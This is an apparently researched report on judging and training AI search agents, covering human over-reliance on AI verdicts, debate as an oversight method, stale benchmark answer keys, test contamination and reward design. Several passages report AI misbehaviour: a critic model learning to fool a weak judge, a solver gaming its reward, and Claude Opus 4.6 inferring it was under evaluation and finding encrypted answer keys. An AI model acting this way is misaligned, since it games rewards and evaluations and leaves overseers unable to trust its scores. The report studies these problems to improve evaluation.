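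Showing raters evidence without a verdict avoids this because they have to draw the conclusion themselves. A quotation can also be useful when the AI has misread it. For example, the fact-checker might find the right paragraph of a regulation but overlook the word "not" and declare the importer's claim accurate. Someone who sees only the paragraph may notice the word, but someone who first sees the verdict with a fluent explanation has much less reason to read carefully.

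People over-relied on the AI even though the display warned in several places that its information could be misleading. Even when the researchers offered a bonus worth an hour's pay for being right at least 80% of the time, people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did much worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong. Every kind of help also made raters slower.

The study's highest figure, 91.3%, comes from a further round in which people rated the uncertain sentences while seeing the search results and evidence. Their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which raised the mix from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this two-point gain, because the researchers opened the round to everyone who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from people new to the task.

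The last round supports that suspicion. By then, individual unaided raters judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% at the start. Combining their majority votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3% accuracy, and using the votes of people who saw the evidence instead gave 90.5%, practically the same. Practised raters had presumably learned to find the evidence themselves. Showing raters the AI's complete output, with its reasoning, verdict and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

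So the benefit of dividing the labour lasted as raters gained practice, but the benefit of the AI's help did not. The importer, who orders such a report perhaps twice a year, resembles the raters in the early rounds and should prefer an agent that displays its quotes more prominently than its assurances. The importer also judges alone, whereas much of the human accuracy in this study came from pooling several votes per sentence. The sentences were mostly of a kind that a layperson can look up, such as whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C. Expertise alone doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since unaided experts were only 60.8% accurate in a test that a later section describes.

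Both the AI and the answers it checked are now old. As AI fact-checkers improve, there will be fewer sentences that people judge better than the AI does, and the researchers call the advantage of combining the two a moving target. Some of the people who worked on this at Google DeepMind have since left to found Sampura Research, a London nonprofit with an initial grant of $11 million. Its first project is to build better judges by combining people and AI systems, and to rank these judges on a public leaderboard.

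### Showing users how the agent worked

Fact-checking single sentences leaves out the steps an agent took to reach its answer. Many products now display these steps, which could plausibly help users spot where something went wrong. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. They used Magentic-UI, a system whose agent operates a web browser and displays its plan, each action and screenshots.

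In the first study, participants ran tasks with the agent and could intervene at any time. One task was to work out how much a family with two small children would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent had not found the child's price and had estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right figure. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive, and several who had doubts did not pursue them.

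The researchers then tried three shorter displays on answers that the agent had already finished: a flowchart of its actions, a written summary with phrases linked to screenshots, and a "specification". The specification listed what the answer had to satisfy and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family did not live in Washington State. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked summary and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative, but it fits the most common reason participants gave for accepting a wrong answer, which was that the agent's process looked sensible. One participant wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

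A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out properly. An agent can plan to "find the regulation, read the labelling section, list the duties", as a good lawyer would, and then open last year's version of the regulation.

For the final study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record of steps. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it led to the relevant step. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Correctly rejecting a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the ordinary one. Accuracy was 77% (37 of 48 judgements) with the new display and 73% (35 of 48) with the ordinary one.

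The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the small gain came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the old display. With the new display, their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. All of these effects are uncertain because there were so few participants, but it is a bad sign that people became more confident without catching more errors. The green ticks may partly explain this. The researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent claimed in its record to have met it, so a tick was a verdict in the DeepMind study's sense, and it had a similar effect.

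Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. For the importer, a line such as "assumes that the lamp is sold as a toy" could be more useful than a page of reasoning, because the importer knows whether it is true. No display gave participants a way to judge completeness. One participant, who was trusting the agent to have searched thoroughly, said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

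### Debate

A person who sees only one side of a case tends to lean towards it. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, presents both sides by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question. A person or a weaker AI then decides which system has won.

The argument for debate is that two equally skilled systems each gain only by winning, so each has a reason to point out any flaw in the other's argument. A false claim should be easier to expose than to defend, because the liar must keep a whole story consistent and the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The judge could not have answered the original question but should be able to settle the small point that decides the debate, for example by checking a quoted passage. If all of this holds, the true side usually wins, and a system trained to win debates learns to tell the truth.

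In experiments, people have judged claims more accurately with the help of AI debate than with a single AI adviser. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half sceptics, judged factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after three rounds of argument between two copies of GPT-4o, both citing sources. With a single GPT-4o adviser, which argued for a randomly chosen side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When the single adviser argued against people who had started out right, half of them gave up the correct answer. The advantage of debate was large for people with mainstream views, but for sceptics it was small enough to be due to chance.

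Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used a stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5, and obscure scientific and technical subjects. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser did not raise it. Debate did correct false beliefs, but 57.6% on two-way questions is not far above the 50% expected by chance. Pooling judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, gave 65.3%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though the fall could be chance. An importer who hands the judging to a cheaper model therefore can't count on debate to improve accuracy.

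One round of argument did little to improve accuracy in two other experiments. In the DeepMind study, the group that saw two opposing outputs was right on 64.9% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 67.3% for the unaided group, a difference that could be chance. Seeing both sides prevented over-reliance, but it also didn't help raters where one of the outputs was right. These raters had twice as much text to read as any other group and may have stopped reading. The model also had no training in arguing both sides. In a preliminary experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who saw one-round debates got 73% of questions right, while the AI alone got 75%.

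That last comparison matters most to users. An adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat, but any search agent worth paying for is more accurate than that. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that simply gave its best answer.

### Measuring whether a method favours the truth

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that the judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. Today's models mostly argue for the correct answer when they are free to choose, so a judge who always believed the AI would score very well until a model had a reason to lie, even though such a judge provides no oversight.

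They propose to measure how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Let p⊤ be the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and p⊥ the probability that the judge gives to the false answer after an AI has argued for that instead. The agent score difference is

ASD = log p⊤ − log p⊥

If the judge believes a truthful AI with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29. If the judge always believes the AI, both probabilities are 1 and the ASD is zero. The two probabilities need not add up to 1 because they come from separate conversations.

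The importer could run a rough version of this test by asking one agent to argue that the night light needs a laboratory test and another, in a fresh session, to argue that it doesn't. If both are equally convincing, the importer can't tell whether a report is right by how convincing it is.

In a small trial with 100 school-level maths questions, debate scored highest of the methods tested. Conversation with a single adviser scored lowest, below a judge who heard no argument. One weakness of the benchmark, which its designers acknowledge, is that it relies on models prompted to argue for a falsehood, and a model lying for reasons of its own might be better at it.

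### Debating a search answer

Earlier experiments found that debate helps most when the debaters have read a text that the judge has not. This favours using debate with search agents, which have seen pages that their users will probably never open. But neither debater can point out something that both have missed.

Two debaters that are copies of one model and use the same search engine are equally skilled, but they also share blind spots. In the case of the registration deadline that parliament moved last spring, both will find the ministry's outdated page. The debater arguing against the old deadline needs the amending law or a news report about it. If the search engine ranks those on page nine, that debater's argument will be weak and the judge will accept the old deadline. Debaters with different search engines, or a pair in which one has access to a legal database, would be better, but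 none of these experiments tested such pairs.

Whether a false claim is easier to expose than to defend depends on what is on the web. The invented exemption for lamps under five watts is easy to expose, because the attacker can ask for the paragraph that grants it and the defender cannot produce one. The old deadline is harder to expose, because its defender has the better document, an official page that states the date plainly.

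A critic can help a weak judge, but it can also learn to fool one. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model at Google DeepMind to solve maths problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to please the judge, and its reward rose as its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy held up for much longer and peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the known correct answers. This is good evidence that an opponent can keep a weak judge useful. But in early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to cap criticisms at 150 words or fewer, and they expect that a critic will usually learn to fool the judge without such limits.

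A user who cannot read the law would face the same problem, because a critic trained to win could raise a plausible doubt about every one of the importer's 100 claims, including the 90 correct ones. Carro and colleagues report a related concern about AI judges who discuss a case among themselves. In panels made up of copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than they gave up a wrong one. In panels of different models, they gave up wrong answers more often. The researchers had planted the judges' beliefs, and the wrong beliefs may have taken hold more firmly.

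Quoted passages are the part of debate that suits search answers best, because the importer can open the page and check whether the sentence is there. Quotes also helped raters in the DeepMind study. But finding the sentence doesn't show the importer what "places the product on the market" means. The two debaters would each quote the same sentence, and the importer would have to choose between two readings of it.

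An ordinary debate also won't turn up a source that neither side mentions. Debaters argue about a claim, and the report contains no claim about the packaging-waste register. One could instead ask "Is this list of duties complete?" and reward the critic for each missing duty. That would make good use of the asymmetry, because one missing duty with a link to the law refutes the list, and the importer can check it with the authority in a short email. If the critic finds nothing, the importer learns only that a second search with the same engine also found no missing duties.

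## How precision scores go wrong as knowledge changes

An importer who cannot judge an agent's reports could still choose the agent with the best test score and trust its reports for that reason. Most such scores are a form of precision, and each depends on an answer key completed on a particular day. The key stays the same until somebody updates it, even though the rules for night lights change every month.

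### Three formulas and what they assume

Let R be the set of pages a system returns and K the set of pages the key lists as relevant. Then

precision = |R ∩ K| / |R|

Few people read far down a list of results, so testers often score only the first k of them. This is precision at rank k:

P@k = (rel₁ + rel₂ + … + relₖ) / k

Here relᵢ is 1 if the key lists the i-th result as relevant and 0 if it doesn't. For written answers the same idea gives factual precision:

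factual precision = claims that a reference confirms / all claims in the answer

Plain precision relies on K containing every relevant page, because it counts any page outside K as a mistake. P@k relies on this only for the first k results, but a perfect score also requires at least k relevant pages to exist. If only two pages cover a country's plug rules, no system can get a P@10 above 0.2. Factual precision relies on a reference that is correct on the day of the test and covers every true claim an answer might contain. A reference that omits packaging law, for example, can't confirm a true claim about packaging.

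Suppose an agent returns ten pages about labelling. Six are in the key, three are relevant but newer than the key, and one is irrelevant. Measured precision is 0.6 and true precision is 0.9. In general,

measured precision = true precision − u + w

where u is the share of returned pages that are relevant but missing from the key, and w is the share that the key still lists as relevant although they no longer are. In the example u is 0.3 and w is 0. If two of the six listed pages describe a repealed rule, w rises to 0.2 and true precision falls to 0.7, but measured precision is still 0.6.

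A tester who records which pages are unjudged can at least report a range for precision. With six pages judged relevant, one irrelevant and three unjudged, precision lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The range accounts for u but not for w, because the key lists the pages about the repealed rule as relevant.

### Four kinds of change

Sometimes the fact itself changes. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2023 test whose answer key lists China as the world's most populous country, although India now is. That entry is a stale label, meaning it was right when written but is wrong now. With this label, the test marks the current answer wrong and the outdated one right.

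Expert opinion can change while the facts stay the same. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics advised parents to keep peanuts from children at high risk of allergy until the age of three. Since 2017 US guidelines have advised giving such infants peanut foods from as early as four to six months. A label based on expert advice is harder to correct than a population figure, because the old advice did not become wrong on a particular date, and for some years two competent doctors might have written different answer keys.

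Pages also appear, move and vanish. If a key identifies relevant pages by web address and the ministry reorganises its site, an agent that finds the regulation at its new address gets no credit. In *LongEval at CLEF 2025*, Cancellieri, El-Ebshihy and colleagues (2025) compared monthly snapshots of pages from the French search engine Qwant and found that snapshots further apart in time shared fewer pages.

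Finally, a new page can be relevant even though nobody has judged it. Search engine evaluations have long counted unjudged pages as irrelevant. To test whether the roughly 100,000 pages in *BrowseComp-Plus* were enough, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) added about 9.7 million unjudged pages. The share of known evidence pages that their best search model placed in its top five fell from 14.5% to 11.6%, and precision at rank 5 also fell. Some of the added pages may have been good evidence that was scored as irrelevant. But part of the loss was probably real, because an agent using that search model also answered fewer questions correctly, 7.1% instead of 10.4%. The retrieval scores alone cannot show how much of the drop came from each effect.

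### How a stale key reverses a ranking

Suppose a quarter of the entries in an answer key are out of date. Agent A reads current pages and gives the current fact 95% of the time. Agent B relies on what its model learned in training and gives the fact as of the key's date 95% of the time. The two agents are equally accurate on the entries that haven't changed. On the outdated entries, grading against the key counts A's correct answers as wrong and B's outdated answers as right.

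| | Unchanged facts (75%) | Changed facts (25%) | All facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, scored against the key | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| Agent B, scored against the key | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Agent A, in truth | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Agent B, in truth | 95% | 0% | 71% |

An importer who trusted the test would buy the agent that is wrong about almost every recent change in the law.

Even a key with fewer stale entries can reverse the ranking. If a share s of the entries is stale, A's true accuracy is a, and B scores b against the key, then A scores (1 − s)a and B's true accuracy is (1 − s)b. The ranking is wrong whenever b lies between (1 − s)a and a/(1 − s). For example, if only 3% of entries are stale, a is 95% and b is 93%, B scores about a point higher than A, although B's true accuracy is 90%. The leading agents are often only a few points apart, so a few stale entries may be enough to change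 their order.

If 2% of the importer's rules change each month, the stale share of the answer key after t months is 1 − 0.98ᵗ, which passes 25% after a little over 14 months.

The example is extreme because one agent is always current and the other never is. If two agents are equally up to date, an outdated answer key lowers both scores by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same. The key is most misleading when used to compare an agent that searches with one that answers from memory.

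Search agents differ a good deal in how much they rely on memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested this on BrowseComp, OpenAI's set of 1,266 questions with short, hard-to-find answers. Without search tools, one model got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depended on facts less than 90 days old, and no model got more than 2% of these right without tools. With tools, GLM 5.1 was the best of seven open models on the old questions, at 68.0%, but got only 33.9% on the new ones. DeepSeek v3.2 was the worst on the old questions, at 51.4%, but came second on the new ones, at 37.6%. Human testers solved 30% of the old questions and 31% of the new, so the new ones were probably no harder to search for.

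The old answers are still correct, so this reversal comes from memory and not from stale labels. The old test is still somewhat useful, since its ranking of all 11 models agreed fairly well with the new one (a rank correlation of 0.74, where 1 means the same order). But some models changed position enough that the old ranking could mislead someone choosing an agent for recent law. An agent that depends on its memory behaves like agent B when knowledge changes.

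### How stale the common tests are

To measure how far popular tests had aged, Jiang and colleagues took five tests of factual knowledge released between 2017 and 2023 and picked out the questions whose answers can change. Search engines and language models then looked up the answers as of 19 July 2025. For each question the researchers had the key's answer y, the current answer y* and a model's answer ŷ, and from these they calculated three measures:

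dataset drift score = share of questions with y ≠ y*

evaluation misleading rate = share with ŷ = y* and ŷ ≠ y

temporal alignment gap = share with ŷ = y* minus share with ŷ = y

The drift score describes only the key. The misleading rate counts the current answers that the key marks wrong. The gap is positive when a model agrees more with current facts than with the key. In the example above, the drift score is 25%. Agent A has a misleading rate of about 24% and a gap of about +24 points, while Agent B has a misleading rate of 0% and a gap of about −24 points.

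Between 24% and 64% of the time-sensitive questions had outdated answers. The eight models' misleading rates ranged from about 8% to 24%, and the gap was positive in 70% of cases. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions with supporting passages, the old passages made the problem worse. One model had a gap of +2.7 points without the passage and −12.2 points with it, presumably because the model followed the outdated text. A search agent could make the same mistake if it opened the ministry's old page.

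One reviewer of Jiang and colleagues' paper multiplied the drift scores by the share of time-sensitive questions in each test and found that only 0.8% to 8.8% of all questions were outdated, and less than 3.2% in three of the five tests. The researchers replied that their measures concern the questions whose answers can change, and that models regularly lose points on those questions for being right. Both are correct, but the reviewer's figures are the better guide for somebody comparing models on general knowledge. The importer asks almost nothing except time-sensitive questions, so the original drift scores are closer to the firm's situation.

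Reviewers also criticised the lack of any proposed remedy and, more important for the numbers, the small amount of human checking. People checked 105 of the looked-up answers and found 89.5% correct. When the look-up fails on a label that is still right, the label counts as stale, so up to about ten points of the 24% could be error. BoolQ's 64% is hard to believe, because it would mean that almost two thirds of the time-sensitive answers had switched between yes and no since 2019. Random yes-or-no answers would contradict the key only half the time.

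The misleading rate has a further problem, because two of the models it scores also helped to extract the "current" answers from the search results. These were GPT-4o-mini, which had the highest rate on four of the five tests, and Qwen2.5-14B, which had the highest on the fifth. The researchers suggest that newer models suffer more because they know more recent facts. But if a model misreads a question the same way when extracting the answer and when being tested, its wrong answer counts as an up-to-date one that was unfairly marked wrong. On the Natural Questions test, the published rates imply that GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 192 of the 193 questions with outdated labels, which is improbably good for a small model. The evidence that old tests contain stale labels is solid, but the penalties reported for particular models are unreliable.

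### The same search systems, month after month

Cancellieri and colleagues ran LongEval, a competition that keeps its answer key current by building a new one for every snapshot. In its web task, teams trained search systems on data from June 2022 to February 2023 and then ran them unchanged on snapshots from March to August 2023. The organisers inferred which pages were relevant from Qwant users' clicks and scored the systems with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant pages near the top of the first ten results.

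Almost every system scored lower in August than in March. The March leader, for example, went from 0.546 to 0.368. The order of the systems hardly changed, however. Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree, is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reverse order) / all pairs

The correlation between the competitors' rankings was 0.930 for March and May and 0.893 for March and August, so only about one pair of competitors in 20 changed places in five months. Every competitor faced the same changes, and their ranking stayed nearly the same although their scores shifted.

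August had different queries, pages and labels, so the drop in scores doesn't show that the systems got worse. The organisers therefore also measured each system's lead over BM25, an old word-matching method that faced the same changes. A system that favoured pages users had clicked in earlier months lost 29% of its score, while BM25 lost 10%. The click-based system still came second in August, so old clicks remained useful, but they helped much less than before.

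Rankings were less stable on a second task, searching scientific papers. Between November 2024 and January 2025, τ was 0.500, which means that roughly a quarter of the pairs of systems swapped order. The two systems that tied for first in November finished seventh and eighth in January. Part of this change is probably chance, because the November test used only 99 queries, but a ranking that changes this much in two months is a poor basis for a purchase.

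Clicks are also weak labels for questions whose answers users cannot judge. They record which result looked useful, so a new answer key built from clicks has the same problem as the votes on Search Arena.

### Asking about today

A test can avoid an outdated answer key by asking about the present each time it is run. *LiveResearchBench* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2025) contains 100 research tasks, many with a placeholder for the date that testers fill in for each run. Because such questions have no fixed answers, the researchers use checklists. The checklist for a task on the size of the US market for business AI services includes "Does the report provide the market size for 2024 and 2025?"

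A checklist item that asks whether a report gives the market size never goes stale, because it doesn't contain the answer, but a report with an invented market size would pass. Likewise, the importer's report could give the old registration deadline and still pass an item that asks "Does the report give the registration deadline?" Another score checks statements against their cited pages, but it measures whether the pages support the statements, not whether the statements are true. Live checklists keep the measure of coverage current but lose most of the test of whether a report is accurate.

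*DR-Arena* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) keeps reference answers current by creating them from newly collected web pages. A model picks a trending topic, opens a page about it and follows links to build a tree of pages. It then writes a question that requires several of those pages, along with a grading checklist based on their text. Two agents answer, the model compares their answers, and the questions get harder until one agent clearly wins.

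Two experts checked 64 rounds and found 89.1% of the checklists factually correct according to the source pages. So about one checklist in nine contained an error on the day the model wrote it, which is worse than a key with 3% stale entries. These errors affect both agents, and errors in a new checklist are less likely than stale entries to favour an agent with old knowledge. But if the tree includes the ministry's outdated page, the checklist contains the old deadline from the start, and the experts' check against that page would not reveal the error.

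Gao and colleagues present their ranking's close agreement with Search Arena (a rank correlation of 0.94 for six models) as evidence that the ranking works, but the agreement shows only that their system predicts what voters like. They also acknowledge that nobody can repeat a test exactly on the live web, because pages and search rankings keep changing. They add that freezing the search environment would bring back contamination, because agents may already have seen the test's material.

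Human editors can supply fresh answers too. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, took 100 Wikipedia articles that volunteers had written since March 2025 and that had passed Wikipedia's review for "good articles". Agents wrote articles on the same subjects in December 2025, and a model measured how much of each Wikipedia article the agent had covered:

coverage = facts in the Wikipedia article that the agent's article confirms / all facts in the Wikipedia article

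Coverage is a form of recall, and the best agent reached only 30.8%. A second score measured support. The researchers counted statements that contradicted Wikipedia, which made up between 7.6% and 24.7% of the total, depending on the agent. They did not calculate factual precision against Wikipedia, which would have penalised every true statement the articles left out. This is a sensible way to handle an incomplete reference, but it still assumes that Wikipedia is right. It also requires a good article on the topic, and Wikipedia does not have one on night-light labelling in ten countries, for example. The articles start to go out of date on the day the testers collect them.

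*LiveBrowseComp* excludes every question whose answer might change within the 90-day window, such as a film's total earnings. This keeps the answer key from going out of date, but it also removes the kind of question the importer asks.

### Freezing the web

The opposite fix is to have every agent search the same fixed collection of pages, so that the available information doesn't change during the test. To build one, Chen and colleagues started with the 1,266 BrowseComp questions and had OpenAI's o3 model look for pages that supported each answer. Student annotators then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. The final set has 830 questions and 100,195 pages, including many misleading ones.

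Freezing the pages that agents search makes comparisons much cleaner. When the researchers gave GPT-5 a better search model, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%, and they could be sure that changes to the pages hadn't caused the gain. They also found that most of the questions can be answered from the evidence pages, because GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% correctly when given those pages directly.

A frozen collection also allows experiments that nobody could run on the live web. *LiveBrowseComp* removed from this collection every page that supported an answer and had six models search what remained. The models averaged 6.2% correct, compared with 26.1% when they answered from memory alone. They must have abandoned many correct answers when the search failed to confirm them.

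A frozen test cannot measure whether an agent finds out that something has changed. The ministry's page never goes out of date in the frozen collection, so an agent that knows about a later amendment loses a point for mentioning it unless the question asks about the older date. These collections also stay in use for a long time. For example, *CORE* (2026), published in November, tests agents on BrowseComp-Plus and on a copy of Wikipedia from 1 November 2023.

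Researchers disagree about whether to test search agents on the live web or on a frozen collection of documents. *DR³-Eval* (2026) criticises live-web testing for its "uncontrollable temporal volatility", while the designers of live tests object to outdated answers and memorised questions in frozen ones. A developer who wants to know whether a new search model helps should use the frozen collection, but a buyer learns little from it about whether the agent is right this month.

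### Putting dates on answers

A third repair keeps the old answers and adds the period in which each was correct. The key would list "register within 30 days of the first sale" as valid until last spring and "register before the first sale" as valid from then on. A tester can ask for the rule as of a date in either period and score the answer against the entry for that period. Agents A and B would no longer trade places, because the key would give B credit only for questions about the past. This method works less well for expert opinion than for laws, because expert opinion rarely changes on a single day.

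The main task is noticing when an entry in the answer key is out of date, because an entry that nobody has rechecked looks the same as one that is still correct. Automatic rechecking is cheap. In reply to a reviewer, Jiang and colleagues put the cost of looking up current answers to 798 questions at $49.53, or about six cents each. But their look-up was wrong about 10% of the time, so replacing every entry with its result would make a key worse unless more than about a tenth of the entries were out of date. If 2% of answers change each month, a key takes about five months to reach that point.

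It is better to use the look-up to flag disagreements with the key for a person to check. Three months after a key of 100 rules was finished, about six entries would be stale. The look-up would flag most of those and perhaps nine correct ones, so a lawyer would have about 15 entries to check instead of 100. She would miss only the stale entries where the look-up made the same error as the key, for example because it relied on the ministry's old page. Disputes between agents and the people who maintain a key can also expose errors, as a later section describes. Keeping the key current matters even more when developers use it as a training reward, because a stale key then teaches the agent outdated answers.

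### Agents that find the answer key

Another weakness of tests on the live web is that their questions and answers are often online. An agent that searches for a question's unusual wording may find the test itself.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three degrees of this problem on six medical tests. In the mildest, the search results point to pages associated with the test, such as a site that hosts datasets. In the second, the agent reads a page containing the question or the text it came from. In the worst, it reads a page with both the question and the answer. To detect the worst cases, the researchers had a model read what the agent had retrieved. On one test, this method found 83% of the cases that people had identified and raised no false alarms.

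In the main experiments, the agent Tongyi DeepResearch found a page with the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions from MedMCQA, an old collection of Indian medical entrance exams. The published figures imply that it got about 95% of those questions right and 85% of the others, compared with 87% overall. If the two groups were equally difficult, finding the answers added two to three points to the total score.

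The researchers say that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%, apparently based on 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The agent got 24.8% of all 149 right and 20.8% of those without any sign of contamination. However, it found an explicit answer for only three of the 149, which can account for at most two points. Most of the other suspicious cases involved only search results that pointed to a test-related site, and the researchers found that this alone doesn't reliably help. On two of the six tests, the agent scored higher on the questions with no such results.

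Commercial agents had the same problem to different degrees. On 60 of 100 questions from American medical licensing exams, Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have raised its score, but they made the test useless as a measure of searching. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on these questions, probably because it searches curated sources such as the medical database PubMed. On a test made from PubMed articles, it had leaks on 78% of the questions.

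More capable agents may be harder to keep away from a test's answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that 11 of 1,266 answers came from the test's own materials. In nine cases the agent found ordinary leaks, such as papers and blog posts that discussed the questions. In the other two, the model worked out that it was probably being tested, identified the test and obtained the protected answers. The summary *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* gives the rate as 0.87% when several agents worked together and 0.24% with a single agent. These numbers are too small to change the model's overall score much. But BrowseComp measures how well an agent can find an obscure page from a few clues, and an agent that is better at this is also more likely to find the answer key.

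Contamination can also hide stale labels. An agent that copies an outdated answer from a leaked answer key gets the point, while an agent that ignores the leak and finds the current answer loses it. The highest-scoring agents then seem to agree with the key, so the tester may not notice that it is out of date.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend isolated test environments, published records of each search, and private or newly generated questions. Private questions would stop most leaks, but outsiders could not check the answer key for outdated entries. A buyer would have to trust the tester to keep it current.

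## How rewards for search agents go wrong

An outdated answer key harms training as well as testing, and a faulty judge model or rubric can do the same when its scores are used as rewards.

### Training by trial and reward

Developers usually start with a language model that can already write and call a search tool. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts the same question several times, and its attempts differ because it chooses words partly at random. A program gives each attempt a reward R. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

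advantage of an attempt = (its R − the group's average R) / the group's standard deviation

The algorithm then makes the model more likely to produce the words and queries from attempts with a positive advantage, and less likely to produce those from attempts with a negative advantage. The update excludes the text of retrieved pages, since the model didn't write it. After hundreds of these updates, the agent does more of whatever the reward favoured.

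Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, write the usual reward for a search agent as follows. At each step the agent's state is the question plus all queries and documents so far. It can issue another query or give an answer:

R = 0 for a query

R = F(answer, key) for an answer

F is 1 if the answer matches the key, 0 if it doesn't, and somewhere in between for a partial match. The agent is rewarded only for its last action. Developers can also reward individual searches, or have a judge model grade the finished text against a rubric, a written list of criteria.

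| Reward for | What it depends on | What it does not register |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Whether the answer matches the key | How the agent arrived at it |
| Each search step | Whether a formula or judge model rates the step as useful | Pages that no query brought up, and errors in the rating |
| Meeting a rubric | How many criteria a judge model ticks | Anything that no criterion mentions, and errors in the ticking |

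An answer reward needs questions with short, known answers. The importer's report of 100 claims has no such answer, so a developer who wants to train on reports like it will probably need a rubric.

### Right answers from bad searches

A reward based only on the final answer does not separate the steps that helped from those that didn't. If an agent searches for the wrong thing, finds nothing useful, and then gives the right answer from memory, it gets a reward of 1, and training makes the useless queries more likely along with the answer. Another agent may find the right regulation but misread it and get 0, and training then discourages the good search.

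Xiong and colleagues found signs of this in Search-R1 and R1-Searcher, two agents trained with rewards only for final answers. Both did well on the kind of questions they had trained on and worse on unfamiliar ones. They also often retrieved few of the pages known to contain the evidence, which suggests that many of their correct answers came from memory. The small version of Search-R1 that answered 7,405 questions with 296 searches may be an extreme case of answering from memory.

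In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained search agents on 2,234 artificial questions, each made of a chain of clues. The agents could search, open a page and find a keyword in it. When they were rewarded for the answer alone, their number of tool calls fell during training, rose slightly and then kept falling. They learned to guess from the last few clues without checking the others.

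That strategy worked within the limits of training, where the agent could handle about 64,000 tokens (word fragments) per question. Under that limit, reinforcement learning raised the larger model's score on BrowseComp from 12.2% to 16.0%. When the researchers doubled the limit, the trained model scored 18.9%, compared with 20.5% before reinforcement learning, because it had learned not to use the extra room to search. On questions that all versions handled within the shorter limit, the answer-only agent also cited slightly fewer pages than before (3.5 instead of 3.8).

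### A stale key as a reward

The agent can also learn to disregard the pages it reads. Suppose a training question asks when an importer must register, and the key still has the old deadline of 30 days after the first sale. The agent makes four attempts:

| What the agent did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered from memory without searching | 30 days after | 1 | +0.58 |
| Found the new law and followed it | Before the first sale | 0 | −1.73 |
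| Found the new law and answered from memory anyway | 30 days after | 1 | +0.58 |
| Found the ministry's outdated page and followed it | 30 days after | 1 | +0.58 |

The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training discourages the only attempt with the correct answer and encourages the third, in which the agent had the right page but ignored it.

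A single stale entry does little harm among thousands of good ones. To see how many it takes, let r be the share of questions an agent gets right by following current pages, m the share it gets right against the key from memory, and s the share of stale entries. If the memory is as old as the key, following pages earns (1 − s)r on average and relying on memory earns m. Memory therefore pays better once

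s > 1 − m/r

With r at 95% and m at 80%, the threshold is about 16%. If 2% of a key's answers go out of date each month, the key passes that threshold in nine months, and Jiang and colleagues found larger shares of stale answers among the time-sensitive questions in older tests. If the stale answers cluster in certain topics, the agent may learn to distrust pages on those topics long before the average reaches 16%. Registration deadlines would be such a topic, and the importer most needs an agent that trusts recent pages when checking them.

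### Rewarding each search

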